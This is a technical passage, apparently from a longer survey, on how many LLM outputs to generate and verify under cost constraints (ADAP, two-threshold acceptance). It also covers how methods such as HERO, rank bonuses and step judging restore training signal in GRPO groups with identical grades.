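Jain and colleagues used the same cut-off for every task. Dughmi and colleagues (May 2026) ask how many outputs to generate and check when prompts differ in difficulty. In their model, generating and scoring one output costs $c_g$, and one check costs $c_v$. The search ends only when an output passes, and a search that generates $N_g$ outputs and checks $N_v$ of them costs

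$$J = c_g N_g + c_v N_v.$$

Let $h(r)$ be the probability that an output with score $r$ passes. Suppose for now that someone knows $h$ and how often each score occurs, and let $J^*$ be the lowest expected cost they can achieve. After seeing a score, they can discard the output and start again, with an expected cost of $J^*$ still to come. Or they can check it, which costs $c_v$ and leaves $J^*$ still to pay with probability $1-h(r)$. Checking is better when

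$$c_v + (1-h(r))\,J^* < J^*, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad h(r) > \tau = \frac{c_v}{J^*}.$$

The best policy is therefore a single threshold on the probability of passing. Dughmi and colleagues prove that $\tau$ is the unique solution of

$$c_v\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(h(r)-\tau,\,0)\bigr] = \tau\, c_g,$$

where the average is over the scores of new outputs. At this value, generating one more output costs exactly as much as it saves on average.

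For example, suppose generating and scoring an output costs 1 dollar and checking it costs 10 dollars. Half the outputs have scores that imply a 0.4 chance of passing, and the other half have a 0.05 chance. If only the better half lies above the threshold, the equation becomes $10 \times 0.5 \times (0.4-\tau) = \tau$, so $\tau = 1/3$, which is between 0.05 and 0.4 as assumed. The expected cost is $10 / (1/3) = 30$ dollars. We can confirm this by counting directly. Each new output costs 1 dollar plus an average of 5 dollars for checks, and it ends the search with probability 0.2, so the expected cost is $6/0.2 = 30$ dollars. Checking every output would cost $11/0.225$, or about 49 dollars.

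The threshold depends on prices as well as probabilities. In this example, checking the weaker half would be worthwhile only if a check cost less than about 0.29.

### A method that doesn't need the probabilities

In practice, nobody knows $h$ for a new prompt. The method that Dughmi and colleagues propose, called ADAP, uses only the order of the scores. It works in rounds whose budgets grow roughly twofold:

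1. For round $s$, find all whole numbers $0 \le j \le b$ for which $c_g 2^b + c_v 2^j$ is at least $2^s$ and less than $2^{s+1}$ times the smaller of the two costs. If there are none, skip the round.
2. Take the largest $b$ and the largest $j$ found. Generate and score $2^{b+1}$ new outputs, and allow up to $6 \times 2^j$ checks.
3. Add the new outputs to the unchecked ones from earlier rounds, and rank them all by score.
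4. Check from the top down, removing each output that fails. Stop as soon as one passes. If none passes within the allowance, start the next round.

When generating an output costs 1 and checking it costs 10, ADAP generates 8 outputs in its first non-empty round and can check up to 6. In the next three rounds, it generates 32, 64 and 128 new outputs and can check up to 12, 24 and 48. Easy prompts usually finish in the first non-empty round, while hard ones get a larger search. In the example above, ADAP finds a passing output in that round about 86% of the time, and its expected cost is about 42. This is more than the ideal 30, mainly because ADAP generates outputs in batches, but less than the 49 for checking every output.

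ADAP relies on the assumption that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. Under this assumption, Dughmi and colleagues prove that ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times the ideal. They also prove that some assumption is necessary, because without any restriction on how scores relate to correctness, every method has cases in which it costs at least $c_v/(4c_g)$ times the ideal.

The factor of 154 is too large to be a practical reason for using ADAP at ordinary cost ratios, where the case for it depends on experiments. Checking every output as it arrives costs at most $1 + c_v/c_g$ times the ideal, because even an ideal search has to generate outputs until one is correct. At a cost ratio of 10, that factor is 11, and this bound requires no assumption about the scores. The proof matters more when checks are very expensive, because ADAP's bound stays at 154 however much a check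 costs.

### What ADAP saved on maths and code

The maths problems came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of HMMT, a high-school competition. Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated 512 solutions to each, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored them. For code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B generated 512 programs for each medium or hard LiveCodeBench problem, and CodeScaler-8B scored them. The main comparison is with a one-class baseline, which generates a fixed number of outputs for every problem and checks a fixed number of them. Dughmi and colleagues chose those two numbers in hindsight, as the pair that solved every problem with the least work.

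| | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with at least one correct output | 27 of 60 | 83 of 329 |
| Mean AUROC per problem | 0.597 | 0.865 |
| Average cost of ADAP | 1,819 | 748 |
| Average cost of the one-class baseline | 4,597 | 3,788 |
| Baseline cost divided by ADAP cost | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Cheapest possible budgets in hindsight | 602 | 180 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, and 0.5 is chance. The code scorer was above chance on 96% of problems, but the maths scorer was above chance on only 70%. On the other 30% of maths problems, checking outputs from the highest score down could be worse than checking them at random. Even an AUROC well above 0.5 does not show that ADAP's assumption holds, because a scorer can order most outputs correctly and still give its highest scores to wrong ones.

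The ratios of 2.5 and 5.1 come from the paper's main results. Its introduction gives 2.9 and 5.5, which match a more restricted baseline in the appendix. Dughmi and colleagues ran every problem with ten random orderings of its outputs, and the restricted baseline must use one pair of numbers that works for all ten.

Part of the saving comes from stopping early. ADAP stops at the first check that passes, while the baseline runs its full number of checks on every problem. The baseline also has to run as many checks on every problem as the hardest one requires. When it could sort the problems into five difficulty classes in hindsight, it cost 13% less than ADAP on maths and 7% more on code. A fixed policy with the same average cost as ADAP solved 74.4% of the maths trials and 88.0% of the code trials, while ADAP solved all of them.

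ADAP has a perfect success rate because Dughmi and colleagues left out every problem with no correct output among the 512, which was more than half of the maths problems and three-quarters of the code problems. On a problem that the generator can't solve, ADAP never stops by itself. Generating and checking 512 outputs would cost 5,632, over seven times ADAP's average on the solvable code problems. In real use, ADAP needs a cost limit, and much of the total cost could come from prompts that yield no correct output.

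The cost ratio of 10 was also chosen rather than measured. Dughmi and colleagues estimate that running the hidden tests on 42,496 programs took 250 to 400 CPU-hours. At the AWS prices that Orlanski and colleagues list, one check would have cost roughly a third to three-quarters as much as writing and scoring a program. For maths, a check costs almost nothing because it only compares two answers. With a ratio of 1, the baseline still cost 2.4 times as much as ADAP on maths and 3.3 times as much on code.

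### When the pool is finite and already paid for

In each round, ADAP either checks an output or generates another. With a stored pool, only checking remains, so the rounds are unnecessary. Scoring and sorting the pool once, then checking from the highest score down, is enough.

This order is best if higher scores mean a higher chance of passing. Dughmi and colleagues show this by swapping two neighbouring outputs. Suppose the two pass with probabilities $p \ge q$, and let $U$ be the expected remaining cost if both fail. Checking the likelier one first costs $c_v + (1-p)(c_v + (1-q)U)$ on average. Reversing the order adds $c_v(p-q)$, which is never negative. Only the order of the probabilities matters, so the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities.

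If a stored pool has eight outputs, four with a 0.4 chance of passing and four with a 0.05 chance, checking them from highest score to lowest until one passes takes 2.7 checks on average, while a random order takes 3.8. Both orders find a passing output 89% of the time, because both go through the entire pool if necessary. In a finite pool, scores reduce the number of checks but can't raise the success rate unless there is a limit on checks. If every output fails, the search has at least shown that the pool contains no correct output.

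The stopping rule must also change, because the threshold $\tau$ assumes that another output can be generated, which is no longer possible. If a verified correct output is worth $v$, the next check is worthwhile as long as $h(r)\,v > c_v$. With checks costing 10, the four better outputs in this pool are worth checking if $v$ is above 25, and the four weaker ones only if it is above 200.

This rule treats the outputs as independent once their scores are known, but in a real pool, early failures make it more likely that the prompt is too hard for the generator. Suppose half of all prompts are unsolvable, and each top-ranked output for the other half passes with probability 0.4. After four failures, the chance that the prompt is solvable falls from 50% to about 11%, and the chance that the next output passes falls from 20% to about 5%. A good stopping rule should account for this, but the exact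 calculation can become very large. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (2012) reports that when results in a fixed pool carry information about other items, the time needed to compute the best search policy generally grows exponentially with the number of unchecked items.

Better checks may help even if the pool can't grow. In the software tests by Jain and colleagues, increasing the number of attempts from 16 to 21 raised the success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%. Keeping 16 attempts and running the test-writing model five more times raised it to 49.3%, usually at lower cost.

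### Accepting some outputs without a check

ADAP returns only outputs that have passed a check. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) drop this requirement and use two thresholds. Their system rejects outputs with low scores, accepts those with high scores, and sends only those in between to the expensive check. They prove that this is the best form of policy if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of outputs with a score of 0.7 are correct.

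Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to each check and a loss of 4 to accepting a wrong output or rejecting a correct one. If the scores are calibrated, an output with score $w$ is correct with probability $w$, so accepting it has an expected loss of $4(1-w)$ and rejecting it has an expected loss of $4w$. The system should therefore accept outputs that score above 0.75, reject those that score below 0.25 and check the rest. To save checks, a calibrated scorer must also give scores near 0 or 1 much of the time. A scorer that gives every output 0.5 can be perfectly calibrated, but the system would still have to check every output.

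Most reward models aren't calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues adjust both thresholds as results come in, aiming for chosen error rates. Their system also checks a small random share of the outputs it would otherwise accept or reject. Without these spot checks, it couldn't detect that it was accepting wrong answers.

On small Sudoku puzzles, where a model proposed one digit at a time, checking every step solved 44.2% of the puzzles with 5.3 checks per puzzle. The two-threshold system solved 43.1% with 2.9 checks, and using the scores alone solved 33.6%. The system reduced checks by less on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, where it reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, while checking everything reached 63.5% with 2.8.

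Accepting outputs unchecked requires more of the scores than ranking a pool does. The same two thresholds apply to every prompt, so scores have to be comparable across prompts. Training on pairs of answers doesn't ensure this. The error rates that Kiyani and colleagues control are averages over all prompts, so the system can meet its target while accepting many wrong answers to one kind of question.

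A system can also use more than two levels of checking. *CoBa* (2026) describes a sequence that starts by counting how often each answer occurs, then uses a small local judge, and ends with larger verifiers. At each step, a policy chooses the next action within a fixed compute budget. *CoBa* measures compute as the number of tokens each model processes multiplied by its number of parameters, so a token uses more of the budget in a 14-billion-parameter judge than in an 8-billion-parameter one.

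## How rescoring restores differences in groups with identical grades

GRPO computes an output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all eight outputs in a group get the same grade, the numerator and denominator are both zero. Standard implementations then set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. The rewards therefore give no direction for changing the generator's weights. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the weights may still move slightly, because GRPO usually includes a penalty that pulls the generator towards a reference model.

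A reward model can give different rewards to eight outputs that all received the same grade. How much this matters depends on how common groups with identical grades are.

### How often all the grades agree

Suppose each of $G$ outputs passes the checker with probability $p$, independently of the others. All of them pass with probability $p^G$, and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. Both can't happen at once, so the probability of a uniform-reward group is

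$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 3.4% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 72% |

The formula gives the same values for pass rates of 0.1 and 0.01. A checker is therefore most informative on prompts that the generator solves about half the time.

Koyluoglu (November 2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, measured the share of uniform-reward groups on three tasks.

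| Task | Generator | Grade | Uniform groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | Qwen3-1.7B | Final answer matches | 51% |
| Python programming | Qwen3-1.7B | All unit tests pass | 68% |
| Financial research reports | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Share of criteria met, as judged by a language model | 1.1% |

The reports rarely tie because the judge gives partial credit. On the maths problems, the generator failed all eight attempts on 34% of prompts and passed all eight on 17%, so about two-thirds of the groups with identical grades were all wrong.

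The formula greatly underestimates the share of uniform groups when it is applied to a generator's average pass rate. In Koyluoglu's maths training, the average pass rate was 39%, for which the formula gives a share of 2% in groups of eight, but the actual share was 48%. Most of these uniform groups came from prompts that the generator almost always or almost never solved. For the same reason, the share falls only slowly as groups get larger, from 62% with four outputs per prompt to 37% with 16 and 31% with 32.

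The share of uniform groups can also grow during training, because the generator learns to answer more of the prompts correctly. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *From Absolute to Relative* that groups with mixed grades fell below 40% of all groups late in training. Trainers can discard uniform groups and generate replacements, but in one of Koyluoglu's comparisons this took about twice as many outputs.

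### The same tie at selection time

Ties also arise when someone uses tests to choose among stored programs. Often only a few tests are visible, and a larger hidden set determines whether a program is correct. If all eight programs pass the visible tests, or all eight fail, the results don't distinguish between them. The formula above also applies here, with $p$ as the chance that a program passes the visible tests.

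Ties are a problem for selection even when a pool contains both passing and failing outputs. If three programs pass and five fail, GRPO can learn from the difference in grades, but a selector still has to choose among the three that passed. It can keep the outputs with the best grade and return the one with the highest score. The scores need no rescaling, because only their order matters. Jain and colleagues broke ties this way among attempts at software tasks.

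The possible gain from rescoring depends on whether the tied programs all passed or all failed. If they all pass the visible tests, some may still fail the hidden ones, and a good scorer can avoid those. If they all fail a valid visible test, none of them is correct, and the scorer can at best find one that is easier to repair.

### How HERO combines grades and scores

Adding raw scores to the checker's grades is risky because raw scores have no upper limit, and training depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. If a wrong output has a grade of 0 and a score of 5, and a correct one has a grade of 1 and a score of 1, averaging grade and score gives the wrong output 2.5 and the correct one 1.

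Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, designed a method called HERO to prevent this. It uses the reward model AceMath-7B-RM and has four steps:

1. Split a prompt's outputs into those that passed the checker and those that failed.
2. Within each part, find each output's position between the lowest and highest score. If the scores in that part run from $r_{\min}$ to $r_{\max}$, the position is $f_i = (r_i - r_{\min})/(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$, which is 0 for the lowest and 1 for the highest.
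3. Give failed outputs a reward of $-\alpha + 2\alpha f_i$ and passed outputs a reward of $1-\beta + 2\beta f_i$. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, failed outputs get between −0.05 and 0.05, and passed outputs between 0.95 and 1.05.
4. Multiply all the rewards for the prompt by one weight, which is larger when the reward model's scores are more spread out.

Passed outputs always score higher than failed ones if $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1. Tao and colleagues set both to 0.05 when the answers were easy to check automatically, and to 0.1 when some or all were hard to check.

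The weight in the last step is

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma - \bar\sigma)}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for this prompt and $\bar\sigma$ is a running average over prompts. The main text of the paper gives limits of 0.5 and 2.0 with $k = 5$, while its appendix gives 0.4 and 3.0 with $k = 6$. The idea is to emphasise prompts on which the reward model sees clear differences.

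In a mixed group, HERO makes only small adjustments. In the kennel pool, with a range of 0.05 and before the weight is applied, the correct outputs 1, 4 and 7 get rewards of 1.05, 1.02 and 0.95. Output 5 is wrong and gets 0.05, although the reward model scored it above output 7, which was correct by luck. HERO changes the advantages of the three correct outputs from 1.29 each under the checker alone to 1.38, 1.31 and 1.17, so output 7 gets a little less credit.

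HERO has a larger effect on uniform groups, where the checker alone gives no advantages. An all-wrong group may contain correct outputs that the checker marked wrong. On 250 maths problems whose answers are hard to compare automatically, one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the correct ones.

### An all-wrong group, worked through

Suppose four outputs all fail, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and the weight left out for now, HERO gives these results.

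| Score | Position | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.025 | −0.51 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.05 | −1.18 |

The mean reward is −0.00625 and the standard deviation is 0.037, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training now makes the top two outputs more likely and the bottom two less likely, although all four are wrong.

Suppose the scores are 1.002, 1.001, 1.0005 and 1. The gap between highest and lowest is now 0.002 instead of 2, but the positions are still 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the rewards and advantages are the same as in the table. Rescaling therefore gives differences that may be pure noise the same rewards as a clear ranking. HERO's formula adds a small constant to the denominator of the position to avoid dividing by zero, but this makes little difference unless the constant is close to 0.002 or larger.

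The prompt weight should reduce this problem, because the second group's scores have almost no spread. If the running average $\bar\sigma$ is 0.5, the limits and slope in the main text give a weight of 1.65 for the first group and 0.61 for the second. The rewards then range from −0.083 to 0.083 in the first group and from −0.031 to 0.031 in the second.

### Why dividing by the standard deviation undoes this

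The division in the advantage formula removes the difference between the two groups. In an all-wrong group, each final reward is $R_i = w(-\alpha + 2\alpha f_i)$. If the positions have mean $\bar f$ and standard deviation $s_f$, the rewards have mean $w(-\alpha + 2\alpha \bar f)$ and standard deviation $2w\alpha s_f$. The advantage is therefore

$$A_i = \frac{2w\alpha\,(f_i - \bar f)}{2w\alpha\, s_f} = \frac{f_i - \bar f}{s_f}.$$

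Both the range $\alpha$ and the weight $w$ cancel. An all-correct group gives the same result with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. In general, adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* for the case where nothing is added to the standard deviation. Implementations usually add a small constant to it, but even 0.0001 would change the advantages above by less than 1%.

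The weight also cancels in mixed groups because it multiplies every reward for the prompt, but the range doesn't cancel there. Correct and wrong outputs stay about 1 apart whatever the range is.

A narrow range is meant to keep the reward model's scores a minor correction to the checker's grades. With division, however, the best output in the all-wrong group gets an advantage of 1.52, more than the 1.38 for the best correct output in the kennel pool. Without division, and with equal weights, the advantages would be 0.056 and 0.67, so the wrong output would get about a twelfth of the correct output's advantage.

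It is unclear whether HERO's training divided by the standard deviation. Niu and colleagues describe the division as part of standard GRPO, but some variants leave it out, including Dr. GRPO, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Tao and colleagues state that they trained with GRPO in a software framework called verl. Their tables of settings list the learning rate and the clipping range, but not the division.

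The paper does report that adding the weight improved accuracy, which would be surprising if the weight had cancelled everywhere. Perhaps the training skipped the division, or the improvement was a chance difference between runs. The code may also have applied the weight to the advantages after the division. That would fit the paper's heading for this step, "Variance-aware advantage reweighting", although its formula multiplies the rewards.

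Leaving out the division or multiplying the advantages by the weight afterwards would let the weight take effect, but the group with nearly equal scores would still get advantages more than a third as large as those of the clearly separated group. Treating outputs as tied when their scores differ by less than some minimum gap would address the noise more directly.

### Ranks in place of scores

Niu and colleagues replace scores with ranks. If an output has rank $r_i$, with 1 as the best and $r_{\max}$ as the worst, its reward is the checker's grade plus

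$$\tau \tanh\left(\frac{r_{\max}}{r_i} - 1\right),$$

where $\tau = 0.1$. In a group of four, the bonuses are about 0.100, 0.076, 0.032 and 0. Ranks prevent one extreme score from dominating. With scores of 10, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, HERO's rescaling would put the last three outputs almost level, while ranks keep them apart. Ranks don't help with nearly equal scores, because they ignore the size of every gap, and in a uniform group the division cancels $\tau$ just as it cancels HERO's range.

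As a safeguard that HERO lacks, the method caps the advantage of a wrong output at 0.001 and keeps that of a correct output from falling below −0.001. In an all-wrong group of four, for example, advantages of 1.23, 0.63, −0.51 and −1.35 would become 0.001, 0.001, −0.51 and −1.35. Training then discourages the worst outputs while barely encouraging the better ones. In an all-correct group, it encourages the best outputs and barely penalises the rest.

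The ranks come from a model that reads four outputs together and orders them. It ranks a group of eight as two sets of four, so it never directly compares outputs from different sets. Wrong outputs go below correct ones, and correct ones are sorted by length in steps of 2,048 tokens. The model's own order matters only among correct outputs of similar length, so in an all-correct group much of the restored signal may simply favour shorter solutions.

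The model also learned much of its ordering of equally graded outputs from another scorer. To build the training data, Niu and colleagues ranked correct outputs above wrong ones and ordered outputs with the same grade mostly by an existing reward model's scores. Where those scores put a wrong output above a correct one, they used a stronger language model's ranking instead.

They trained two distilled DeepSeek models with this method and compared the results with ordinary GRPO. The table gives average accuracy in percent on eight maths benchmarks and two sets of logic puzzles.

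| Generator | Task | Before training | GRPO | With ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Maths | 52.3 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Logic | 7.4 | 12.5 | 24.8 |
| 8 billion parameters | Maths | 61.6 | 62.9 | 65.9 |
| 8 billion parameters | Logic | 32.4 | 54.3 | 64.8 |

The gains may come from the ranks, the limits on advantages or the preference for short solutions. The preference for short solutions doesn't seem to explain them, since removing it changed average accuracy by only 0.1 points in a separate test. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, the ranking model added little over ranks taken from an ordinary reward model's scores. GRPO averaged 31.3%, the ordinary reward model's ranks gave 31.9%, and the ranking model gave 32.1%. An existing reward model may therefore be good enough to supply the ranks.

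### Ranking only the correct outputs

A correct final answer can follow from reasoning that doesn't support it. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) describe a solution that derives −11 but then states 10, the expected answer. They rank only the outputs that passed the checker, so groups in which every output is wrong still have no signal.

A language model, gpt-oss-20b, reads all the correct outputs for a prompt together and sorts them into tiers. An output earns one point for each correct output below its tier and half a point for each other one in its tier. The method divides this total by the number of other correct outputs to get a score between 0 and 1. It then subtracts the average score and adds the result to the checker's grade.

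Suppose all four outputs in a group are correct, and the judge puts one at the top, two in the middle and one at the bottom. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their final rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. If the judge puts all four in the same tier, the rewards stay equal and the group has no effect on training. Allowing ties avoids the arbitrary order that both HERO and strict ranks impose on solutions the judge rates as equally good.

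This method can penalise correct outputs. If seven of eight outputs are correct, the average reward is 0.875, so a correct output with a reward of 0.5 gets a negative advantage. The limit that Niu and colleagues use would prevent this.

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with different rewards on questions about images and tested it on five benchmarks. Another judge checked whether the reasoning in each solution supported its final answer.

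| Training reward | Correct answers | Correct answers with consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Checker only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Checker and step scores | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Checker and separate written judgements | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Checker and tiers | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Training with the checker alone improved the answers but not the share with consistent reasoning. Ranking the correct outputs cut the share of solutions with correct answers but inconsistent reasoning from 6.2% to 1.2%. The 7-billion-parameter reward model that scored steps did slightly worse than the checker alone. Jia and colleagues found that it helped early in training but became less useful as the generator's outputs changed. The evidence for ranking correct outputs therefore comes from a larger judge that writes out its verdict, not from a small scorer.

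### Judging wrong solutions step by step

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, take the opposite view of which groups need help. They consider a zero advantage appropriate when every output is correct, and add a signal only when every output is wrong. A language model reads each wrong solution alongside a reference solution and finds the first error. If $q$ is the share of steps before that error, the reward is

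$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(q - \gamma)}}.$$

The paper appears to use $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, although it lists them in the reverse order. Suppose four wrong solutions have five steps each, with first errors at steps 5, 4, 2 and 1. The shares of steps before the first error are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which give rewards of 0.95, 0.73, 0.05 and 0.01 and advantages of 1.25, 0.71, −0.93 and −1.03. If all four have their first error at the same step, their rewards are still identical, but Chen and colleagues rarely saw this.

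The position of the first error has a clearer meaning than a reward model's score, and a person can check it. It is still an imperfect measure of progress, because a solution can start with several trivial steps and then fail at the only hard one.

Chen and colleagues first tested whether all-wrong groups contain anything useful by training models on these groups alone, after generating and judging the outputs. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved from 64.2% to 69.5% on the AMC 2023 competition and from 17.1% to 20.4% on AIME 2024, but fell from 83.6% to 83.0% on MATH500.

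Chen and colleagues then added step judging to normal GRPO training. For a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 63.7% with GRPO alone and between 64.9% and 66.2% with step judging, depending on the judge. For four other models, the average gain was 0.7 to 1.0 points. Results on single benchmarks varied more, and some were worse than with GRPO alone. They explain that the method helps least when wrong solutions are short or noisy, or go wrong early.

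The judges were large models such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3, so the method takes much more computation per output than a small scorer. Judging added about 10% to the training time of each epoch in which it ran. It ran for only the first three of 12 epochs, so the total increase was at most about 2.5%.

*RLVP* (2026) describes a related method, VeriGate, which also adds step-level feedback only when the checker's rewards are all the same. This may be safer than adding the feedback everywhere. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a reward that credits steps differently kept accuracy within 3 points of ordinary GRPO when its weight was small, but lowered accuracy by 12.4 points when its weight was large.

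### Fewer ties from the same rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria that an output either meets or doesn't. When a group of outputs is graded against a rubric, they seldom all get the same grade, but pairs of them often tie. The reward is usually the share of available points earned, so two outputs that meet different criteria can get the same reward. Yazdani and colleagues separate many such pairs without any new judgements.

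The method uses a model from educational testing, in which questions differ in difficulty. Each criterion has a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which measures how sharply it separates good outputs from poor ones. A small network predicts $a$ and $b$ from the text of the prompt and the criterion. An output of quality $z$ meets the criterion with probability $\Phi(a(z-b))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of $z$ that best fits both the output's results on all the criteria and an assumption that most outputs are near average.

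Suppose a rubric has two criteria worth one point each, with difficulties of 0 and 2 and a discrimination of 1. One output meets only the easier criterion and another meets only the harder one, so they tie on points. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the quality estimates are about 0.4 for the first output and 0.6 for the second. Whether the second is better depends on the task, since the easier criterion may matter more to readers.

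Yazdani and colleagues tested this on groups of eight drawn from 48 stored outputs per prompt. The share of tied pairs fell from 5.8% to 3.6% on medical prompts and from 20.6% to 19.1% on science prompts. Two outputs that meet exactly the same criteria always get the same estimate, so this method can't separate them, though a reward model that reads the outputs themselves could.

Training with these rewards raised the average share of criteria met by Qwen3.5-4B by 1.7 points compared with ordinary GRPO. The share fell by 0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and rose by 0.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each comparison used one training run per method, so the gain for Qwen3.5-4B is weak evidence that breaking these ties improves training.

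## Whether the restored ranking carries real information

HERO and similar methods rank the outputs in every uniform-reward group, whether or not the scores are informative. The scores may identify the checker's mistakes, which are correct answers in a group graded all wrong or wrong answers in a group graded all correct. They may also reflect differences in quality between outputs that deserve the same grade. For example, if all eight solutions to the kennel problem had reached 147, a good ranking would put any that multiplied dogs by days at the bottom. But the scores may reflect only length, wording or chance, in which case the generator would learn nothing useful from training on them.

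### Correct answers that the checker rejected

Tao and colleagues compared ways of checking answers to their 250 maths problems, whose answers are hard to compare. Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B each answered every problem, giving 750 answers. When testing the reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, they accepted every answer it scored at or above a threshold.

| Method | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
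|---|---|---|
| Strict rule in the verl framework | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| verl's version of Math-Verify | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained to compare answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

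The Math-Verify library accepted only 38.6% of the correct answers. It can reject a correct list of solutions, for example, because the items are in a different order. The reward model accepted 91.7% of the correct answers at the lowest threshold, but also almost half of the wrong ones. At the highest threshold, it accepted fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than verl's version of Math-Verify. The reward model is therefore a poor replacement for a good checker, but HERO uses it only to rank outputs with the same grade.

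The table allows a rough estimate of how useful this could be. Its figures imply that about 52% of the 750 answers were correct, and that the best checker rejected about 122 of these along with all 363 wrong answers. About a quarter of the rejected answers were therefore correct. If the reward model works as well on rejected answers as on the whole set, about 54% of the rejected answers that score 7 or more are correct.

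That estimate may be too high, because the reward model may also give a low score to an answer in an unusual format. Half of the problems were chosen for the benchmark because checkers tend to reject correct answers to them, so ordinary training data should contain far fewer such cases. The table also pools answers to different problems from models of different strength, whereas a ranking within a group compares one generator's outputs on one problem.

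Tao and colleagues measured the reward model's AUROC within groups, using outputs from one training step. The mean was 0.79 and the median was 0.92. AUROC was at least 0.9 in 57% of groups and close to chance, between 0.4 and 0.6, in 14%. But AUROC can only be computed for groups with both correct and wrong outputs, so the result does not show that the reward model ranks uniform groups correctly. All-wrong groups tend to come from harder problems, on which the reward model may be less reliable. In all-correct groups, it has to separate outputs that would all have had the same label in its own training.

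### Programs that passed the same tests

Selection among stored programs gives more direct evidence. Orlanski and colleagues filtered programs with ten tests, which left the survivors tied, and used the full test suite to determine which were correct. They compared their 1.5-billion-parameter scorer with a vote that picks the program with the most identical copies after automatic formatting. The table gives the percent chance that the chosen program was correct, with the highest achievable value in the last column.

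| Problems | Generator size | Vote | Scorer | Full suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 0.5B | 1.65 | **2.15** | 2.16 |
| CodeContests | 1.5B | 5.73 | **5.75** | 7.83 |
| CodeContests | 3B | 12.16 | **13.04** | 14.92 |
| CodeContests | 7B | 17.12 | **18.06** | 20.69 |
| CodeContests | 14B | 25.83 | **28.10** | 31.98 |
| MBPP | 7B | 86.06 | **86.57** | 90.04 |
| HumanEval | 7B | **92.46** | 90.05 | 95.97 |

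On CodeContests, the scorer beat the vote with all five generators, though its lead with the 1.5B generator was negligible. It closed about a quarter of the gap between the vote and the full suite with the 7B generator, and over a third with the 14B generator. Its scores therefore contain information about which tied programs will fail later tests. But on HumanEval, it was 2.4 points worse than counting copies, which needs no model. Of the three sets, only CodeContests was in the scorer's training data, which may explain the clearer gains there.

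The vote is a hard baseline to beat, because correct programs are more likely to have copies than programs with unusual bugs. A scorer that loses to the vote could still beat a random choice among the survivors, but Orlanski and colleagues don't report results for a random choice. Their comparison also covers only programs that passed the same tests, so it doesn't show whether the scorer can order programs that all failed.

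### Putting wrong answers in order

Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring Verifiers*, tested whether models can order programs of different quality. They had GPT-4o write programs for HumanEval and MBPP problems with extended test suites. For each problem, they selected five programs that passed very different shares of the tests, from all to few or none. They compared reward models with language models that wrote ten tests per problem and ranked the programs by the number passed. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each method put the best program first and the worst program last.

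| Method | HumanEval, best first | HumanEval, worst last | MBPP, best first | MBPP, worst last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 68.3 | 62.8 | 70.9 | 40.5 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 77.4 | 53.5 | 74.9 | 39.2 |
| Nemotron4-340B-Reward | 76.2 | 59.2 | 75.1 | 46.0 |
| Tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 79.1 | 80.7 | 68.5 | 73.9 |

The reward models were competitive at finding the correct program but much weaker at finding the worst one. A method that always put the correct program first and ordered the other four at random would put the worst one last 25% of the time. All three reward models did better than that, so they carry some information about wrong programs. The larger AceCodeRM found the best program more often than the smaller one but was no better at finding the worst.

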